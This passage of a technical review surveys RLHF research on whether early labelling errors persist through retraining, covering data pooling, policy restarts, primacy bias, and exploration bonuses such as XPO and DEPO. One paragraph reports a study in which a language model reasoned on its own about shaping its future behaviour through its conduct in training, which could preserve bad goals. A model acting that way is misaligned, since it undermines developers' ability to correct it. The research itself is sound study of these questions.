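Every reward model started from the same pretrained weights instead of continuing from the previous round's model, so old mistakes could reach later rounds only through old comparisons, old reward models or the policy. Wolf and colleagues varied how each of these carried over, running most designs with eight random seeds and one with four.

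They tried three ways of combining the comparisons, restarting the policy from its original weights each time. One used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, another drew 1,000 in equal shares from all rounds so far, and the third pooled all of them, reaching 4,000 by the final round. Pooling gave the highest gold rewards, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 from the original policy. Beyond a divergence of about 200, the first-round policy collapsed to negative gold rewards, while the fourth-round policies stayed positive with all three methods.

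Pooling did best partly because it gave the reward model four times as much data in the last round, so the result doesn't show that old comparisons are as useful as new ones. The equal-shares method is a fairer test because it used the same amount of data as the newest-only method, and it did only slightly better. Still, a team already has its old comparisons, so pooling them needs no extra labels. However, the gold model applied the same standard in every round. If a team's first labels came from confused or hurried judges, pooling would preserve their mistakes, at least until newer labels outnumbered them.

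The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked considerably better, and by the fourth round they came close to matching pooling the data.

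These methods would treat an early mistake very differently. Suppose the first reward model scores a good answer C at −2, the next three score it correctly at 2, and all four score a weaker answer B at 1. The latest model ranks C above B. The average score for C is

(−2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1

which ties with B. The lowest score for C is −2, and it will never rise while the first model stays in the set. Taking the lowest score protects against an answer that one model overrates, but makes an early underestimate permanent.

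### Continuing the policy or restarting it

The choice of starting policy had the clearest bearing on recovery. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the original policy, continuing from the previous round's policy, and a compromise that averages weights:

start of round k = (1 − w) · start of round k − 1 + w · end of round k − 1

With w = 1, the second round continues from the previous policy. With w = 0.5, it starts halfway between the original weights and those at the end of the first round.

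Restarting with pooled data did best. The continued policy never recovered from overoptimising in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A design that combined comparisons by the same rule but restarted the policy each time improved in every round. The compromise improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

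Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the long training, which made the continued policy's answers less varied. This would fit the theory of vanishing gradients, because a policy whose answers are nearly all alike has little variation in reward to learn from. It would be an exception, since language models rarely become so predictable. By the end of the fourth round, the continued policy had trained for 24,000 steps, while each restarted policy had trained for only 6,000. Stopping each round earlier might have prevented some of the damage, and the researchers recommend early stopping for teams that don't restart.

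The continued policy may have stayed bad because its reward model was worse than the one in the restarted design, since a collapsed policy produces poor comparisons for training a reward model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the policy failed to learn from a good reward model. Swapping the reward models would separate these explanations. If the collapsed policy stayed bad when trained on the restarted design's reward model, the policy itself would be the obstacle. If a fresh policy also did badly when trained on the continued design's reward model, the poor comparisons would be at least part of the cause.

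The study also did not use forked runs to test the effect of the early labels. The compromise design comes closest to showing path dependence, since some seeds recovered under the same rules that left others stuck, but the seeds differed in more than their labels. A forked-run test would be feasible at this scale. One run took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus 18 hours for evaluation, so ten first batches with four runs each would need about 2,100 processor-hours.

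Restarting, however, loses the computation spent on the previous policy and any improvement that policy had made. It also limits how far the policy can improve, since each new policy gets only one round of training steps. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the compromise might eventually match restarting, particularly with larger reward models, but four rounds were too few to tell. Gains had slowed after the third round in most designs, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them.

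A restart also helps only if the original policy gave the answers the corrected reward model prefers more often than the current policy does. In the two-answer example, if the original policy gave A 5% of the time, restarting would cut the time to reach 50% from 1,013 units to 25. If it gave A once in 10,000 responses, restarting would increase the time to about 10,000 units. Fine-tuning the policy on a few examples of A would be better than either restarting or continuing from the current policy.

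### Why repeated retraining need not settle

Wolf and colleagues connect their experiment to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. A reward model is "performatively stable" if training a policy on it, collecting comparisons from that policy and refitting gives the same reward model. A theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. If those conditions held, early labels would not affect which reward model training converged to.

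The theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, and it requires a small change in the reward model to cause only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition, because a slight change in reward can make a very different policy the best one. When the condition fails, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but this doesn't show that training has several possible endpoints.

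The theorem also assumes that the policy's answers depend only on the current reward model. Apart from randomness in training, that is a reasonable approximation if every round restarts the policy. A continued policy also depends on all the earlier reward models that trained it, so two runs with identical current reward models could still collect different comparisons. A reward model may also be stable but wrong, as a decoy is.

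### Slow learning under a correct reward

A policy can also fail to learn when the reward has been correct from the start. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. RLVR has no learned reward model, so any primacy bias must come from the policy's own earlier training.

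The experiment started with a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In its first training data, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. The network was then rewarded for correct answers and tested on how often it could find the right digit within several attempts. This rate fell when the new training favoured common digits or used all digits equally. When the new training favoured rare digits, the rate rose at first but later fell as the network forgot the common ones. The rate did not fall for a network that started from random weights. Networks also learned rare digits more slowly when the early data was more uneven.

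The next experiment used a three-billion-parameter language model and a set of mathematics problems. Nguyen and colleagues removed the problems that the model could not solve even after training, grouped the rest by difficulty, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The copies trained on easy problems improved considerably, while those trained on the hardest barely improved and had smaller gradients.

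Nguyen and colleagues argue that the policy stays too close to the representations it learned in pretraining. As evidence, they compared publicly available models, each with a linear approximation around its weights before fine-tuning. The KL divergence between the two was at most 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning. But the models came from different projects, with different data and amounts of training, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

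Rare success could explain much of the slow learning even if the network is not rigid. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 85% of batches, and every reward is 0. The digit experiment is ambiguous in the same way. A network with random weights guesses all ten digits about equally often, while one trained on uneven data seldom guesses the rare ones, so the fresh network's advantage may come from its more even guesses. Resetting only the final layer of the trained network would help separate the two explanations, because it would even out the guesses but keep the learned representations.

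The learning was slow but did not stop. When training on hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the test problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. But it also became unable to solve some easier ones, so its overall score fell. The paper reports only one run per setting, so the smaller differences in its results may be noise.

This form of primacy bias, like a tendency inherited from the base model, isn't path dependence on early labels. It would become relevant if an early reward error made good answers rare in one copy. That copy would then have the same difficulty that a pretrained model has with a hard problem. A few hundred steps on a faulty reward can make an answer rare, though they are unlikely to make a network as rigid as pretraining might.

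Preference training has one advantage over verifiable rewards here. A program that checks answers gives every wrong answer a 0, while a reward model can score one bad answer above another. If the reward model ranks bad answers in a useful order, the policy can improve before it has produced a good one.

In all these cases the policy lags without aiming to resist correction. However, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that a language model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its conduct in training would shape later models. In their examples the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but they warn that similar reasoning could let a model preserve bad goals.

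## Choosing comparisons by what the reward model does not know

An underrated answer's reward estimate can be corrected only if the policy produces the answer and a judge compares it with another. Most of the systems described so far leave this to chance. Deliberate exploration is meant to make such comparisons happen sooner, using estimates of how uncertain each reward is. Some methods generate several answers to a prompt and send the judge the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Others add a bonus to the training objective so that the policy produces more answers whose reward is uncertain but might be high.

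### Several reward estimates instead of one

An ordinary reward model gives an answer a single score, which doesn't show how many labels support it. An ensemble gives several scores, and their spread is a rough measure of uncertainty. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble of ten small networks, or heads. All ten take as input the same language model's embedding of an answer, which is its internal representation, but each starts from different random weights. A penalty for moving far from those weights keeps the heads from becoming too alike.

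For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, and one of four rules chose two of them for a simulated judge:

- Passive sampling took two answers at random.
- Boltzmann sampling favoured answers with a high predicted reward, using a single reward model.
- Infomax took the pair for which the heads' predictions of the judge's choice varied most.
- Double Thompson sampling picked a head at random and took its highest-scoring answer, then picked further heads until one ranked a different answer first.

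Suppose eight heads score answer B highest and two score answer C highest. Double Thompson sampling will then compare B with C almost every time, even though the average prediction favours B. If 30 further picks of a head all give the first answer again, the rule chooses the second answer at random from the candidates, so even an answer that every head underrates has some chance of being compared.

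Double Thompson sampling did best over five runs. It matched passive sampling's performance at 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept using labels on answers that were uncertain but clearly poor.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also followed one prompt on which reward models trained with double Thompson sampling and with Boltzmann sampling ended up favouring different answers. Boltzmann sampling was the best rule that used no uncertainty estimates. The judge preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. With double Thompson sampling, the ensemble's average prediction sometimes favoured the second answer, but its uncertainty range always included the correct preference, and by 40,000 labels the average favoured the first answer. The reward model trained with Boltzmann sampling still favoured the second.

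This example comes closer than any other in these experiments to showing exploration undo a mistake. But it is one prompt, chosen as an illustration, and the two answers differ in reward by only about 0.3. Training used only the latest 3,200 labels, so the first labels can't have been holding the Boltzmann model back directly. More importantly, the experiment leaves out the part of the loop that makes early underestimates dangerous. Gemini Nano never changed, and the final system generated 100 answers and returned the one with the highest predicted reward, so a low score never made an answer rarer among the candidates.

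### Google DeepMind's 2026 system

Asghari and colleagues restore that part by training the policy as the labels arrive. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an index from 0 to 100 as an extra input. Index 0 gives the ordinary reward estimate. Each other index selects a pair of small networks and adds their outputs to that estimate. The prior network in each pair stays fixed at its random starting weights, while the differential network learns from the labels.

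Suppose two prior networks score the same answer 0.5 and −0.5. If labels on similar answers indicate a reward of 0.2, the differential networks can learn to add −0.3 and 0.7, bringing both estimates to 0.2. If no similar answers have been labeled, the gap of 1 is likely to remain. The extra networks add less than 5% to the reward model's nine billion parameters.

For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The system computes the chance that the first answer wins under each of the 100 indices and sends the judge the pair for which this chance varies most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a judge's choice between these two would give the reward model useful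 information.

The baselines were the offline, periodic and online versions described at the start, all with about the same number of parameters. The online version is the best control for pair selection because its main difference is that it chooses pairs at random.

### The affirmative nudge

Online training had a problem of its own. After some number of batches, performance collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Going back to an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate limited the damage but gave worse results than their own fix, a small positive number ε added to every training signal:

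signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

If the reward model gives the first answer in a pair a 60% chance of winning, the two answers get signals of 0.10 and −0.10 without the nudge. With a nudge of ε = 0.02, they get 0.12 and −0.08, and two answers rated equally good both get 0.02 instead of 0.

This probably helps because a negative signal takes probability away from an answer without determining where it goes. Some may go to answers that nobody has scored, including nonsense. The nudge makes the policy slightly more likely to keep giving the answers it already gives. It can't bring back an answer that the policy has stopped giving, because only sampled answers receive it.

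A run that collapses after many batches also complicates any test for lock-in, because bad early labels may appear to have caused the collapse when the update rule is at fault.

### What the tenfold gain measures

The version with uncertainty-based selection needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the score of offline training on 200,000 labels. The score was the probability that a simulated judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro would prefer the trained policy's answer to the original model's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

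Pair selection accounts for only part of this large measured gain. The offline baseline also lacked fresh answers and the nudge. Online training with random pairs had both, and it also did much better than offline training.

The often-quoted thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

They projected from the fitted values of a and b that their method would do as well with one million labels as offline training would with one billion. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline projection assumes 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had.

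The formula also assumes that every method's win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. A method that permanently missed a better kind of answer might level off below 100%. The formula can't represent such a plateau, so the projection can't be evidence against lock-in.

### How much faster an underrated answer returns

Pair selection should help in the earlier three-answer example, where unlucky labels had made the best answer, C, rare. If C makes up a small share q of the policy's answers, a random pair includes it with probability about 2q. A set of 16 answers includes it with probability about 16q, so even a perfect rule for choosing a pair from that set can find C at most eight times as fast as random pairs would.

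| η | Prompts per comparison of C, random pair | Prompts per comparison of C, best pair of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 17 |
| 5 | 16 million | 2 million |

An eightfold gain is useful at η = 1, but at η = 5 the policy is still stuck for practical purposes.

The variance rule may also fail to select C when it does appear. Suppose two heads disagree by 2 points about the difference in reward between two answers. If their estimates are −1 and 1, they predict win rates of 27% and 73%. If their estimates are −6 and −4, they predict 0.2% and 1.8%. The disagreement about reward is the same, but the standard deviation of the predicted win rate is about 30 times smaller in the second case. A comparison with C therefore appears less informative the more the early labels underrated C.

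The heads' mistakes are also not independent, because the heads all learn from the same labels, as ensembles in robot control do. In this system they also share one embedding, which changes only when the ordinary reward estimate is trained. If early training has made C's embedding nearly identical to that of a bad answer, each of the 100 estimates will score the two alike. The random prior networks can't separate them either, because they take the same embedding as input.

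The 2024 and 2026 systems have opposite weaknesses. Drawing candidates from a fixed model keeps C available but can waste labels on poor answers, as infomax did. Drawing them from the current policy avoids those answers but also loses C if the policy has wrongly learned not to produce it.

### Adding a bonus to the objective

Selecting pairs doesn't change which answers the policy produces. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues proposed alongside their lower bound for undirected sampling, does. It adds one term to the DPO loss:

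minimise: −Σ log σ(β · log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))) + α · Σ log π(ỹ)

Here y⁺ is the winner of a comparison, y⁻ is the loser, and σ is the logistic function. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) acts as the reward, so the first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The answers ỹ come from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the second sum makes those answers less likely, so the policy samples other answers more often.

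This follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts as if the best possibility consistent with its data were true, and either gets a high reward or collects labels that correct its mistake.

In the two-answer problem from the lower bound, with β = 0.01, online DPO may compare *b* with itself for 134,000 labels before the better answer, *a*, appears. The reference policy and the best policy fit those labels equally well, but XPO's bonus favors the best policy because log π(*b*) is about −37.5 under it and almost 0 under the reference policy. XPO therefore switches to the best policy after the first label, and its second comparison is very likely to be between *a* and *b*.

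The bonus can also outweigh an unlucky result. If *a* loses that comparison, which happens 38% of the time, the label counts against the better policy by about 0.28 in the loss. With α at 0.01, the bonus from two reference answers counts in that policy's favour by about 0.75, so XPO keeps trying *a*. Online DPO would go back to *b* and not actively try *a* again.

But the three-answer example turns out differently. For a policy with a separate logit for each answer, a gradient step on the bonus changes the logit of y roughly in proportion to

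π(y) − π_ref(y)

At η = 1, the misled policy gives C 0.37% of the time and the reference policy gives it 5%, so the bonus pushes C down further. The bonus pushes B up because the misled policy already gives B more often than the reference policy. XPO moves the policy away from the reference policy, which helps with untried answers but not with an answer that training has wrongly made rare. In XPO's main version, C recovers because one answer in each pair comes from the reference policy, not because of the bonus.

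Xie and colleagues prove that the number of labels XPO needs doesn't grow exponentially with 1/β. They assume that XPO minimizes its objective exactly, which is hard to do because the bonus makes the objective non-convex.

Xie and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds, with and without the bonus. On two chat benchmarks, the model scored 29.4 with the bonus and 27.3 without it (AlpacaEval 2), and 27.2 with it and 24.9 without it (Arena-Hard). They warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by 3 or 4 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the bonus helped.

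### Bonuses that favour the wrong answers

In the theory behind XPO and similar methods, the bonus goes to reward models under which the best KL-penalised policy has a high value. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this formulation has no effect under the usual KL penalty. One explanation is that comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every score increases the bonus without changing the policy. With some other penalties the result is worse, because the bonus favours answers that the reference policy already gives often.

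Li and colleagues concede that the practical versions avoid this problem. XPO's actual bonus, the sum of log π(ỹ), fits their framework. Their criticism therefore applies more to the general formulation than to the algorithm that Xie and colleagues ran.

Their remedy is a family of bonuses that shrink as the policy gives a reference answer more often. The simplest is −π(y|x), averaged over answers from the reference policy. In practice, they apply the bonus only to the answer that lost each comparison, so that winners keep gaining probability. This can make an early mistake worse, because if C loses to B by bad luck, the bonus makes C even less likely on that prompt.

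The gains in ordinary training were small. Under the KL penalty, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 beat its starting version in 78.4% of comparisons after DPO, 79.7% after XPO and 79.7% to 81.0% with the new bonuses. For a Llama-3-8B model, the figures were 73.1%, 72.4% and 74.3% to 75.0%. The variety of wording in the answers hardly changed.

Li and colleagues got clearer results on a harder test. They removed mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained the model on the remaining 12,000. They counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The model solved 23.2% of AIME 2025 problems when trained with DPO, and between 28.2% and 29.5% when trained with the new bonuses. This suggests that a bonus can help when good answers are uncommon. But every training pair contained a correct answer, so the test doesn't show that a bonus can help find answers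 the model never produces.

An exploration bonus can also keep training stuck on uninformative comparisons, which it is meant to prevent. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example for VPO, a related method that measures uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline policy. One answer has a reward of 1, two have a reward of 0, and the baseline mostly gives the good one. If the first pair contains only the two bad answers, the bonus inflates both of their estimated rewards, because their difference from the good answer is uncertain. Training then compares the two bad answers again, which does not reduce that uncertainty.

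With a probability of at least 16%, the policy provably stays well below the optimum for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the model allows. With r_max at 1, that is about 11,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and over 240 million when β is 0.05. Because of the exploration method used here, the first pair can decide whether training is, in practice, stuck.

### When one answer always wins

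A different difficulty arises when rewards span a wide range. Suppose answers from the reference policy have a reward of 0, and the learner must choose between two better answers with rewards of 6 and 8. The first beats a reference answer 99.75% of the time and the second 99.97%. Telling them apart by comparing each with reference answers could take thousands of labels, but in a direct comparison the second wins 88% of the time.

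*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the reason earlier guarantees need exponentially more labels as the reward range grows. XPO's bound on the policy's shortfall contains the factor exp(2R_max), where R_max is the size of the range. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so increasing the range from 1 to 3 multiplies the labels needed by about exp(8), or 3,000.

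Their method, SE-POPO, bases the bonus on how often the policy's answers might beat those of a second policy, called the sampler, instead of on how high their rewards might be. It also keeps the sampler fixed for a period, then replaces it with the newly trained policy. As training improves both policies, the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels then grows only polynomially with the reward range.

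Li and Yan reach a similar guarantee by comparing each policy's answers with those of the previous round's policy. Their bound also grows with the square of the number of possible answers, so it is informative for a problem with three answers but not for free-form text.

This remedy conflicts with the simplest protection against an early underestimate, which is to compare against the reference policy, since that policy still produces C. Using a recent policy instead gives closer comparisons, but if it and the current policy learned from the same bad labels, neither may ever produce C.

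### A bonus that counts past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from almost exactly the problem of early underestimates. They point out that a policy may quickly stop giving answers that sparse feedback has marked as poor, and that the mistake may then last for many rounds. Their method, DEPO, measures how well past comparisons cover each new one. It represents a pair by ψ, the difference between the two answers' embeddings, and computes

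b = γ · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), with V = λI + Σ ψ_s ψ_sᵀ

The sum runs over all past comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant. γ sets the overall scale of b, and the method recalculates it every round. If ψ has length 1, λ is 1, and the n past comparisons all had this same ψ, then b is γ/√(1 + n). For a given γ, b falls from γ before any comparisons to 0.58γ after two and 0.1γ after 99.

The value of b depends on how many comparisons were made, not on their outcomes. This makes it well suited to rescuing C, since two unlucky losses reduce the uncertainty no more than two wins would. The embeddings also come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so early labels can't distort them.

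The version that Zhang and colleagues ran uses this idea only weakly. It adds the sampler's past answers to the objective through the term

σ(β · log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + b)

and scales b so that its typical value is 0.02. Because b doesn't depend on the policy, it affects training only by changing the slope of the logistic function. A shift of 0.02 changes that slope by at most about 2%. The recommended setting therefore treats well-covered and poorly covered pairs almost alike.

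Even so, DEPO had the best results on most benchmarks. The next table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores from three experiments that each trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds. The experiments used different preference models as judges during training, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | DPO without a bonus | XPO | Newer bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 27.3 | 29.4 | not tested |
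| Li and colleagues | 25.7 | not reported | 24.9 to 28.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 (POPO), 41.6 (DEPO) |

POPO is the training step inside SE-POPO, and the bonus it uses in practice is much like DEPO's without b. DEPO's comparisons covered somewhat more varied differences between answers than POPO's, but b changes the updates so little that it may not explain DEPO's higher score.

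Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems, using test results instead of a judge. With DEPO, the model solved 62.5% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% with DPO.

### Testing recovery directly

None of these experiments deliberately introduced an early mistake and measured how long it lasted. Average scores are a poor substitute for that measurement. Suppose one run in 20 gets stuck and loses 10 points. A method that fixed every stuck run would raise the average by only half a point, while Xie and colleagues' scores can vary by 3 or 4 points between seeds. A method could also raise the average by 2 points by learning faster in normal runs, without fixing any stuck ones.

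Researchers could test this directly by choosing a kind of answer that the judge likes, such as one that opens with a short summary, and reversing every label involving it in the first 1,000 comparisons. All later labels would be correct. Three copies of the run would then continue, one with random pairs, one with uncertainty-based pairs and one with a bonus. The researchers would count the labels each copy needed before its policy gave such answers as often as the policy in an undamaged run. A fourth copy, taking one answer in ten from the reference policy, would show whether the more elaborate methods improve on that simple precaution.

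The planted error should be tested at several sizes. The variance rule ought to handle a mild underestimate well, since the heads' predictions about which answer wins would still differ. A severe underestimate would test whether the rule fails to select answers that all the heads predict will lose.

### Answers the base model almost never gives

Exploration also has a limit that better uncertainty estimates can't remove. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count two costs separately: the labels a method needs and the answers it has to generate. They describe the base model, which serves as the reference policy, by a coverage coefficient

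C_cov = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

where π* is the best KL-penalised policy. If π* gives an answer nearly always and the base model gives it once in a million responses, C_cov is about a million.

A method such as XPO can keep the number of labels low even when C_cov is huge. But Foster and colleagues prove that any method that can only sample from the base model and from policies trained from it must, in the worst case, generate a number of answers on the order of

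min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β))

A bonus can make a rare answer more attractive, but the system still has to come across that answer or learn enough from similar ones to produce it. The proof covers a simplified class of policies in which only the weights on a fixed set of features change. Real networks may generalise better or worse.

In the three-answer example, the base model gives C 5% of the time, so C_cov is at most 20, and a few dozen samples from the base model will almost certainly include C, however unfavorable its early labels were. But if the base model gives an answer only once in a billion responses, one run may sample it by luck and another may never sample it, and no practical amount of exploration would reliably remove that difference.

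Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and a number of samples polynomial in C_cov. It uses extra computation to sample from the base model and narrow down which answers are worth labelling. They show that methods like XPO, which explore only through a series of trained policies, can't match this in polynomial time.

Exploring an answer one step at a time can further reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a good solution has six steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts. A system that could tell which partial solutions were promising might need only dozens of samples, because it could find each step in about ten tries. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind, assuming that the value of a partial answer is a linear function of known features.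 A reward model trained only on comparisons of finished answers may not provide these values, especially early in training.
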